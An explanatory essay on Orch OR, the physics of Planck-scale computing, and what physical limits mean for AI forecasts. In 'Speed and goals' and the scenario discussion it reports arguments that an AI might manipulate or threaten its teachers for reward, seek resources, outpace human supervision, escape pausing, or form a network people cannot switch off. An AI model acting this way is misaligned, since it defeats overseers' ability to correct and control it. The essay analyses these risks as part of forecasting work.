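The best-known theory that thought depends on Planck-scale physics is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, which Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff proposed in the mid-1990s. Penrose is an Oxford mathematician who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on black holes, and Hameroff is an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona. If they are right, human brains already depend on the structure of spacetime at the Planck scale, and no ordinary computer can understand things as people do. But in their theory conscious events occur tens of milliseconds apart, so even if it is true, it doesn't support the idea of thinking in Planck-time steps.

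### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any fixed set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers, as long as the rules are precise enough for a program to check each proof. For any such set, Gödel showed how to write a statement G that in effect means "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules proved G, they would prove something false. So if they prove only true statements, they can't prove G, which makes G true.

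Suppose some program F can prove everything a mathematician could ever recognise as true. The mathematician studies F, sees that its rules are reliable, and concludes that its statement G is true. But F can't prove G, which contradicts the starting assumption. Penrose concludes that no program can reproduce human understanding. Hameroff and Penrose use this argument in *Consciousness in the universe* (2014) against "strong AI", the view that all mental processes are computations.

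Few logicians accept the argument. The usual objection is that the mathematician has no way to know that F is reliable. A program that captured a human mind might be far too complicated for anyone to tell whether it ever contradicted itself. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F never contradicts itself, then G is true, and a program can prove that too. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a proof of Gödel's theorem.

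Penrose's argument also assumes that human reasoning is consistent, and it may not be. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that theorems like Gödel's put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so what matters is what they would accept after careful checking. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning to be reliable leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a program. If he is right, Penrose's contradiction is not evidence that the mind isn't a program. There is also no known kind of problem that people can reliably solve but no program can.

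If understanding were beyond computation, the brain would need physics that is beyond computation too. Quantum computers don't provide this, so Penrose looks for it in measurement, the part of quantum mechanics he considers unfinished.

### Collapse through gravity

A quantum object can be in a superposition of two places at once, but anyone who measures its position finds it in only one. Physicists disagree about whether this change, the collapse of the quantum state, is a real event. Penrose thinks that it is, and that gravity causes it without any observer. An object in two places would curve spacetime in two different ways at once. He argues that this is unstable, so that the object settles into one place after an average time of about

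τ ≈ ħ/E_G

E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For an object in two places, it is the energy needed to move two copies of the object from the same position to their actual separation, against their mutual gravity. Heavier objects have a larger E_G, so they collapse sooner. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier derived a similar formula in a different way. Palmer's limit on quantum computers uses the same kind of energy.

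For an event that takes 25 milliseconds, the formula gives

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10^-34) / 0.025 ≈ 4 × 10^-33 joules

Hameroff and Penrose at one point give E_G as 10^-29 joules, which does not fit their own formula. The correct figure is about a trillionth of kT, the typical heat energy of a molecule at body temperature. They argue that E_G can be far smaller than kT because it only determines how long the superposition lasts and doesn't have to drive any process in the brain.

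Their proposed site is the microtubule, a hollow protein tube about 25 nanometres wide that helps give a cell its shape and carry materials around it. Microtubules are made of units called tubulins, and each neuron has about 10^9 tubulins. In Orch OR, tubulins in many neurons enter a joint superposition, carry out a kind of quantum computation and then collapse together. According to the theory, this collapse is a moment of conscious experience and selects tubulin states that influence which neurons fire. "Orchestrated" means that the brain organises the superposition and keeps it isolated until it collapses by itself.

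To estimate how much of the brain this would take, Hameroff and Penrose assume that each atomic nucleus is displaced from itself by about its own width. For one carbon nucleus of mass m and radius a, the energy is roughly Gm²/a, or 10^-47 joules. A 25-millisecond event therefore needs about 4 × 10^14 such nuclei. They estimate that this takes 2 × 10^10 tubulins, or 20,000 neurons if 0.1% of the tubulins in each neuron take part.

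A computer could do every part of this calculation. In the current version of the theory, the moment of collapse is random, as in radioactive decay. Hameroff and Penrose separately assume that unknown physics makes the choice between outcomes neither random nor computable, so evidence for gravitational collapse would not by itself support Penrose's claim about understanding. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) objects that they are appealing to a theory of quantum gravity that does not yet exist.

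### The speed of a conscious event

Orch OR uses the Planck scale as a threshold for collapse, not as a clock rate. A collapse happens when the two versions of spacetime differ by roughly one Planck unit, measured by multiplying the size of the difference by how long it has lasted. The difference in a brain would be tiny, so reaching the threshold would take a long time. A 25-millisecond event lasts 4.6 × 10^41 Planck times and is 25 times as long as the shortest interval between two firings of a neuron.

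In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose suggested that collapses might take only 10^-8 seconds. Conscious moments would then follow a slower beat, whose frequency is the difference between the frequencies of two nearly equal vibrations. For example, vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would beat 40 times a second. But 10^-8 seconds is still 2 × 10^35 Planck times, long enough for an H100 chip to complete 18 clock cycles.

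Faster collapses need more mass in superposition, and Hameroff and Penrose estimate that the 2014 version would involve about 10^9 neurons, or 1% of the brain. They also write that a ten-kilogram cat in a superposition of alive and dead could collapse in far less than the Planck time. This seems to be a mistake, because even if the whole cat were in two separate places, their formula would give around 10^-27 seconds, more than 10^16 Planck times. Collapsing in one Planck time would take an E_G equal to the Planck energy. It would also leave almost no time for computing, which in Orch OR happens before the collapse.

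### Can a quantum state survive in the brain?

Orch OR works only if the superposition lasts until gravity ends it. Normally the surroundings disrupt it first, through a process called decoherence. An ion or water molecule that bounces off a superposed object carries away information about where the object was, and the object soon behaves as if it were in only one place.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long quantum superpositions could last in the brain. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of its membrane at once, and collisions would destroy the superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. He also considered an electrical kink travelling along a microtubule. If the kink were in two places about 24 nanometres apart, nearby ions would destroy the superposition in 10^-13 seconds.

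In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accepted that whole neurons can't stay in superposition, but objected that Orch OR doesn't involve the kinks in Tegmark's calculation. In Orch OR, the two superposed positions of each nucleus are only a few femtometres apart, about ten million times less than Tegmark assumed. Using this distance and a different description of tubulin's electric charge, they calculated that superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. Their estimate rose to 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds when they assumed that ordered water and a gel of protein filaments shield whole bundles of microtubules.

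Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark had tested a different model. But without the shielding, even their longest time is 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond event. They also used the electric dipole of a single tubulin, and a joint state of 2 × 10^10 tubulins should decohere much sooner because its surroundings can disturb it in many more places. They noticed that Tegmark's formula gives superpositions shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experiments show. Their own version has the same flaw, so neither set of numbers is very reliable. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives a recalculated time of 10^-9 or 10^-16 seconds, depending on the type of interaction.

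### Testing gravitational collapse underground

A direct test of Penrose's formula would require putting a fairly heavy object in two places at once. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, calculate that the superposition of a 10^-12 kilogram mirror in one proposed experiment would collapse in 2 to 13 milliseconds. Physicists have put around 10^16 carbon atoms into a joint superposition, but it lasted only about 10^-12 seconds.

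Donadi and colleagues instead looked for radiation, which Diósi's model predicts as a side effect of collapse. In the model, collapse constantly gives particles small random pushes, and charged particles emit radiation when pushed. Halving R₀, the length over which each particle's mass is spread, makes the radiation eight times stronger.

The team placed a germanium detector inside lead and copper shielding in the Gran Sasso laboratory and analysed 62 days of data. They counted 576 events in the relevant energy range and expected 506 from known background radiation. Penrose's approach suggests setting R₀ to the natural spread of a nucleus's position, which is about 5 × 10^-12 metres in cold germanium. By the team's formula, the detector should then have recorded about 140,000 extra events. To fit the data, R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10^-11 metres, about 11 times that spread.

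*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) reports a search using a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, which raised the minimum R₀ to 4.5 × 10^-10 metres. In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026), Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, including Diósi, explain what these results exclude. The Gran Sasso experiment ruled out Diósi's equation for collapse when combined with Penrose's value for R₀, but the equation can still hold if R₀ is large enough. Other models avoid the limit because their random pushes contain few high frequencies. They write that the formula τ ≈ ħ/E_G on its own "was not tested at all".

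Penrose has a different way to avoid the radiation. He thinks collapse works retroactively, so the particle was always in roughly one place and never received a push (McQueen 2023, *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*). He has not given this idea an exact mathematical form, which makes it hard to test.

A larger R₀ would rescue Diósi's equation but not Orch OR. It spreads out the mass, which lowers E_G, so a collapse within 25 milliseconds would need far more tubulin. McQueen cites a calculation that it would take 4 × 10^17 neurons, about four million times as many as a human brain has. Hameroff and Penrose must therefore rely on Penrose's unfinished version or find another theory of collapse.

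### Anaesthetised rats and glowing proteins

Hameroff and Penrose think that anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum states in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay the effect. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by timing how long the anaesthetic isoflurane took to stop eight rats from righting themselves when turned on their backs. After receiving epothilone B, the rats kept this ability for an average of 69 seconds longer. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 600 experiments.

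However, every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, and rats can build up tolerance to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer in their late sessions than in their early ones. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance explains at most about 40 seconds of the main result, but they did not run an untreated group on the same schedule.

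*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that a later study of mice broadly replicated the effect with other drugs, so microtubules may well play some part in anaesthesia. Such a role doesn't require quantum states, because microtubules have ordinary functions in neurons that a drug could affect. Wiest (2025), who was one of the researchers on the rat study, draws a much stronger conclusion from this kind of evidence in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*.

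Other experiments use tryptophan, a component of tubulin that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light. Energy from the light migrates about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, which Ma and Wang think is too far for ordinary hopping between molecules to easily explain. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane cut this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Another group found signs that networks of tens of thousands of tryptophans emit light cooperatively, an effect called superradiance. Most of this work used microtubules outside living brains, and none of it shows that microtubules perform quantum computations or that gravity is involved.

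| Quantum state in microtubules | Duration |
|---|---|
| Travelling kink (Tegmark) | 10^-13 s |
| Light-driven state in tryptophan, measured | about 10^-8 s |
| Tubulin without shielding (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^-5 to 10^-4 s |
| Tubulin with assumed shielding (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^-2 to 10^-1 s |
| Needed for the 2014 version of Orch OR | 10^-8 s |
| Needed for the original version | 2.5 × 10^-2 s |

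The measured state lasts long enough for the 2014 version of the theory, but that version also needs a state spanning 10^9 neurons. In the tryptophan experiments, the energy travelled less than 8 nanometres, the length of one tubulin.

Hameroff and Penrose also cite work by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which found that microtubules respond strongly to alternating currents at certain frequencies. They treat a resonance at 10 kilohertz as evidence of quantum states that last 10^-4 seconds. But classical objects such as church bells also resonate, so a resonance doesn't show that a superposition exists, and its frequency doesn't show how long one would last.

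Researchers have yet to do some of the most informative experiments. In October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* still called for direct measurements of quantum coherence in microtubules and proposed testing whether anaesthetics at clinical doses reduce the cooperative light emission. A positive result would strengthen the link with anaesthesia, but Ma and Wang point out that Orch OR would still lack a clear rule connecting a particular collapse to a particular experience, such as the redness of red.

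### What Orch OR would mean for digital chips

Hameroff and Penrose hold that quantum states collapse in all matter, including silicon, but that the collapses in a chip would not be organised for thought. Each would be at most a moment of "proto-conscious" experience, with no meaning or cognition. On their theory, a digital computer would therefore not be conscious, whatever its program or speed. It would also lack real understanding, which they think depends on the non-computable outcome of each collapse.

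The theory would limit what digital AI can do only if Penrose is right that understanding is not computable. Hameroff and Penrose accept that people do many things on "auto-pilot", without consciousness, and they don't name any practical task that no program could do. If gravity causes collapse but Penrose's Gödel argument is wrong, a digital system could match human behaviour without being conscious.

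Their theory would also raise estimates of the brain's computing power. If each of a neuron's 10^9 tubulins switched ten million times a second, one neuron would perform 10^16 operations a second, which is their conventional estimate for the whole brain. A brain of 10^11 such neurons would match more than a million Rubin data centres. But this calculation counts every possible switch as useful computation, as Reilly and Lloyd did with chemical bonds. Ma and Wang describe recent work in which microtubule oscillations seem to influence firing in cultured neurons, though other laboratories still need to confirm the result.

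Orch OR would allow a machine to be conscious if it held an organised superposition that processed information and stayed isolated until gravity collapsed it. Today's quantum computers would have trouble meeting the last condition because their qubits displace so little mass. For the electron in a quantum dot that Palmer considers, E_G is at most about 10^-55 joules, so gravity would take at least 10^21 seconds to collapse its state, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

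## What this changes in forecasts of AI

Few forecasts of AI depend on exotic computers, because few assume more computing power or faster thinking than ordinary matter can provide. Forecasts for the next several years assume silicon chips, and even very high estimates of what AI could eventually do can be based on better software, better chips and more electricity.

### How far ordinary technology could go

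In February 2025 Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimated how much effective compute could grow before AI reaches physical limits. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Twice as many chips would double it, and so would a training method that needs half as many operations.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
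|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 |
| Better chips | 6 | 19 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| More chips, using the Sun's full output | 9 | 33 |

The software figure is the largest and the least certain. It starts from the 100,000-fold gap, or five orders of magnitude, between GPT-6's expected training and a human lifetime of learning. But the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their time on focused study, and better data could teach them more. Evolution also found the brain's methods by blind search, under tight biological constraints. Davidson estimates that improving on the brain could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a software total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13.

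The chip figure is the gap between early-2025 hardware and Landauer's limit. The production figure starts from an estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by about 3,000. Together these allow 300,000 times as much power for AI, which the production figure rounds down to five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's light would give another factor of a billion.

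None of this needs Planck-scale physics, because the only physical limits in the calculation are Landauer's limit and the supply of sunlight. Chips running at Landauer's limit on the Sun's whole output would perform about 10^46 8-bit operations a second.

A companion article, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), gives 13 orders of magnitude for software in its summary but 12 in its main text, where the totals are 23 and 32. The February note now gives 13, for totals of 24 and 33. This difference hardly matters, because the range for software alone spans eight orders of magnitude.

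An exotic computer would raise these totals only if it did more operations per joule. A machine that ran a billion times faster on a billion times the power would not raise them, because energy is the limit. Reversible logic could raise them a great deal, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, but the reversible circuits engineers are building save energy by running slowly.

Forethought estimates that effective training compute has recently doubled about every three months. At that pace, growth of 24 orders of magnitude, or 80 doublings, would take 20 years, and the full 33 orders of magnitude would take 27. That pace is unlikely to hold while engineers surround the Sun with solar panels, but the calculation shows how much growth could come before anyone needed a new kind of matter.

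Progress could also stop far below these limits. That depends partly on whether doubling research effort more than doubles the improvement. If it does, progress from AI systems that improve AI will speed up, and otherwise it will slow down. For software, Forethought estimates 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and therefore gives about even odds that software alone could sustain an acceleration. Including chip design raises the odds to about 75%, and adding chip production raises them to 90%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

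Forethought estimates that, if the recent relationship between compute and capability held, advances in software, chips and production would together bring 8 to 11 jumps in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This estimate extends a trend based on a few models across many more orders of magnitude than anyone has observed, so it is a poor guide to what a system with that much effective compute could do.

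### What physical limits leave open

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June and revised in November, addresses that problem. By its standard, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually any problem. The experts have ten years and the technology of 2010, and the ASI should finish in a tenth of the time or less.

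They list the limits on such a system, including the speed of light, Landauer's limit, Bremermann's limit, the Bekenstein bound and the halting problem. They also include more ordinary limits, such as the time experiments take, the time and energy needed to build things, and the imprecision of all measurements. They caution that these limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about particular achievements, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the climate of pre-industrial times.

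A physical limit settles such a question only when someone also knows how much computation the task needs. Breaking a 256-bit code by testing every key, for example, would mean trying about 10^77 keys, which would take more than 10^23 years even at 10^46 operations a second. The limit rules out that method, but not a more efficient attack. Nobody knows how much computation a cure for ageing needs, or whether computation is the main obstacle, so raising the limit with black holes or quark matter would not settle the question.

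Genewein and colleagues examine four routes to superintelligence: larger scale, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. None requires an exotic computer. The researchers count substrate independence among AI's advantages over people, but they mean that a program can move to any sufficiently powerful digital computer.

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives physics a larger role. He works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN and first published the paper in Japanese in 2018. He assumes that people will eventually build whatever physics permits and economics rewards, and describes four outcomes:

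- One AI gains an advantage that no rival can counter.
- Treaties or rivalry stop any AI from getting that far, though one still could.
- AI systems reach a limit before any can dominate, and form a network that people depend on and cannot switch off.
- AI never learns to act without human instructions.

The outcome depends on six constraints, which concern an AI's autonomy, its ability to redesign itself, energy efficiency, the time it takes to develop new hardware, the difficulty of outpredicting rivals, and the speed of light. The first outcome requires an AI to overcome or avoid all six.

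Huge gains in computing power might bring an AI only modest advantages over its rivals. To dominate them, it has to predict what they will do, and the computation required often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra day of foresight doubled the calculation, a million times more computing power would add 20 days. The full increase of 24 orders of magnitude available on Earth would add 80. Takahashi concludes that a small lead in speed or prediction isn't enough for dominance, though a lucky temporary lead could become permanent if the AI used it quickly.

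Two AI researchers had already argued about whether physical limits matter. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his six reasons was that any machine must obey physical limits such as the speed of light. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that such limits exist but may be too far away to have any effect people would notice. He added, much less plausibly, that the constants of physics might change.

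The Forethought figures support Yampolskiy's position on physical limits, but they don't address Walsh's other worry, that intelligence may have limits of its own. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships, based on an observed link between brain size and social group size in primates. No law of physics sets that limit, and nobody knows whether machines have a similar one.

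Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that if each improvement is half as large as the last, a system can improve forever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that some series with shrinking terms grow without limit, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... That is true, but this series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. Researchers have to measure how quickly returns fall, since they can't infer it from the ultimate limits of matter.

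### Minds that wait for the world

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "speed superintelligence", a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites his argument that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person. Signal delays would let a brain-sized machine of ordinary matter run at roughly that speed, so this idea doesn't need an exotic substrate either.

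Walsh objects that speed is not intelligence, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training, and that an old Intel 286 processor was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if sped up. The processor is the better example, but it only partly supports his reply. Given the right program, the old chip would produce the same transcript as a new one, but too late to be useful. More speed would make the transcript arrive in time, but it can't supply a method that a program lacks unless the program can use the extra time to search for one.

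In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines software minds living in a virtual world, where a faster computer speeds up the minds and their world equally. The minds would notice the speedup only if they looked out at the physical world, which would seem to slow down. At a million-fold speedup, one second of a person's speech would seem to them to last more than eleven days.

If a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it gets less information for each unit of its own time. It can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, but Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can extract from a fixed amount of information. Some tasks have an obvious ceiling. In noughts and crosses, a player who already follows a perfect strategy can't gain anything by thinking faster.

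### The part of a project that has to happen in real time

Suppose a research project takes people ten years, and 1% of that time, about 37 days, goes on things that have to happen in real time, such as growing cells. An AI that thinks s times faster shortens only the other 99%. If p is the real-time share, the project takes this fraction of the original time:

p + (1 − p)/s

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

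| Speed of thought compared with people | Time spent thinking | Whole project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 36 days | 73 days | 50 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.6 days | 40 days | 91 times |
| 1 million times | 5 minutes | 37 days | 100 times |
| 2 × 10^40 times | 2 × 10^-32 seconds | 37 days | 100 times |

The last row is the ratio of the time a nerve signal takes to cross the brain to the Planck time. With a million-fold speedup, ten years of thinking would take about five minutes, so going from there to thought at the Planck scale would save only those five minutes.

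The usual reply is that a better thinker needs fewer experiments. If an AI halved the time spent waiting for experiments, the overall speedup would rise from 100 to 200, which no increase in thinking speed could achieve. It could reduce the waiting by spending subjective centuries on data that people have barely examined, designing experiments that answer several questions at once, or running a thousand experiments in parallel. This reply is strong, but it doesn't support the case for exotic substrates, because an AI that thinks a million times faster than people would already have plenty of time to plan.

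Simulation could replace some experiments. According to Takahashi, if the basic physics is known and the question is how a large system behaves, a simulation may run faster than the real system. If the question concerns the basic properties of matter, the simulation has to track finer details than those under study, and usually takes longer than an experiment. Discovering an unknown process is harder still, because the AI has to test many hypotheses. He therefore expects physical experiments to limit how quickly an AI can move to new kinds of hardware.

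This also weakens Yudkowsky's old argument for runaway speed, which Hutter quotes. If computing speed doubles every two years of research and computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, adding up to four years. If the argument were literally true, a chip's clock cycle would shrink to the Planck time after about 111 doublings, just before the end of the fourth year. But each generation of chips needs physical work as well as thought. If that work took even one month per doubling, 111 doublings would take more than nine years. Forethought points out that a new chip factory takes years to build.

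The share of work that must happen in real time varies by field. It is close to zero for pure mathematics. If a ten-year medical project includes a five-year trial that nobody can shorten, the largest possible speedup is a factor of two. A forecaster estimating the effect of fast AI on a field should therefore look first at what the field has to wait for.

### Speed and goals

Moving a program to a faster computer doesn't by itself change its aims, which come from its design and training. If the same program runs on two chips that follow its instructions exactly, and receives the same inputs in the same order, it makes the same choices on both.

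The main arguments that advanced AI might have dangerous aims don't involve hardware. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Takahashi expects autonomous systems to seek resources because resources help them predict events, and better predictions help with nearly any goal. Hutter argues that when many AI systems compete and copy themselves, those that want more computing power will tend to get it and spread, whatever goals their makers started with. Each argument has its critics, but its strength doesn't depend on whether the AI runs on silicon or nuclear matter.

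The clearest example is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it has no substrate. Hutter still thinks it would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward.

Speed can change what an AI does even if its goals stay the same. A system with more time to search before a deadline may find a better plan, or a loophole that a slower system would miss. Speed also makes supervision harder. In the ten minutes a person takes to review a decision, an AI running a million times faster could do the equivalent of 19 years of thinking. Hutter expects people to record fast minds and study the recordings in slow motion, but fall further behind as they do.

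People could respond by slowing the machine down. As Genewein and colleagues note, a digital computer can run at different speeds or stop for any length of time, so whoever controls the hardware can slow or pause the AI. Other AI systems running at the same speed could also help check it. Some exotic computers would remove these safeguards because nobody could, for example, pause a black hole or inspect its memory halfway through a calculation.

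The hardware an AI runs on could also affect how much it competes with people for matter and energy. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which computers spread through more and more matter. He calls the first interesting for people outside and the second a threat to them. An AI confined to tiny, dense machines wouldn't necessarily be safer, though, because density doesn't reduce the energy it needs. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need as much power as the Sun gives off. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible would have reason to improve its computers and spread them through more matter.

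### What moves forecasts for the next few years

Near-term forecasts depend much more on how quickly researchers improve AI than on the ultimate limits of matter. The best recent evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

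METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

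METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the present acceleration. Faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Readers can't check all of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

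These estimates change a forecast a lot. Progress that would have taken six years at the old rate would take 4.6 years at 1.3 times that rate, three years at twice the rate and two years at three times the rate. No discovery about black holes or quarks could change a forecast for 2030 nearly as much, because engineers would still have to turn it into a working machine.

The bottleneck argument applies to this research too. In July, METR (2026) published an analysis of Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output may not have grown as much. In a standard economic model, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, eight times the code with the same amount of other work would give √8, or about 2.8, times the output in this model.

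If the other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have no use for more than about twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests a looser bottleneck, unless much of the extra code is verbose, low-quality or of little use. Kwa, who did the analysis, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but says that others at METR disagree.

Other recent advances, all made on ordinary chips, also point to software and research methods. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's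 early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### The case for the very long run

Exotic substrates matter most to forecasts that cover centuries or more. If growth continues, people or their machines may eventually reach the limits of ordinary technology, and what remains possible will then depend on physics that seems remote today. Anyone estimating how many minds could exist in the future has to decide whether 10^46 operations a second is the most one star can support.

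Even there, less exotic improvements come first. Computers that gave off their heat at 3 kelvin in deep space could erase 100 times as many bits per joule as computers at room temperature, though they would need enormous radiators. Reversible logic could increase efficiency much further. Both approaches use known physics and ordinary matter, and neither requires a fast machine.

Smart makes the bolder long-run claim that all advanced civilisations shrink into something like a black hole. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he compares this transcension to biological development, in which identical twins grow up alike in many ways despite countless random differences. Centauri Dreams calls the trend towards density and efficiency "STEM compression", after space, time, energy and matter, and describes the Planck scale as its final barrier.

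The hypothesis would help to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. It predicts that radio signals from a young civilisation will stop once it transcends, and that planets with signs of life will be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilisations would already have transcended. But a lack of signals fits equally well with there being no civilisations to detect, and a shortage of planets with signs of life could have many causes. A signal from a very old civilisation would count against the hypothesis, though not decisively, since Smart allows for rare failures to transcend.

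His evidence for the destination is weaker than his evidence for the trend. Computers have become smaller and more efficient, but this shows only that there was room to improve. The problems of programming a black hole, correcting its errors and reading its output would remain. *The transcension hypothesis* also lists an attraction that works against fast thinking. Clocks run slowly near a black hole, so a civilisation there would see the outside universe speed up. Waits for distant events would feel shorter, but only because the civilisation would be thinking more slowly by outside clocks.

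Another reason to keep an open mind is that AI might discover new physics. Takahashi points out that experiments have explored only energies below about a trillion electronvolts, and that no theory yet unites all the forces. He says nobody can be certain that the speed of light is the final limit, though no one has shown a way to send information faster. Any limit on exotic computers could change if the theory behind it is incomplete.

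AI's rapid progress in mathematics makes such a discovery more likely, but only some of the work resembles mathematics. A computer can check a proof by itself, so an AI can propose and test ideas as fast as its hardware allows. It could find a consistent theory of quantum gravity this way. But a consistent theory can still fail to describe the universe. If several theories fit the known facts, someone has to test them against new experiments or observations.

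Direct tests at the Planck energy would be extremely slow, however fast an AI could think. With today's magnets, they would need a 3,000-light-year accelerator, and a particle would take more than 3,000 years to complete one lap. An AI might instead look for indirect effects, as astronomers do when they check whether distant gamma rays arrive blurred or late. It might also find a theory that predicts something new at energies people can reach. This is the most promising route, because one well-chosen measurement could rule out many theories.

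A theory of Planck-scale physics that passed every test could still rule out computers at that scale, or allow them without showing how to build one. Physicists have had the equations that describe black holes for more than a century, but no one has a practical way to make even a small one.
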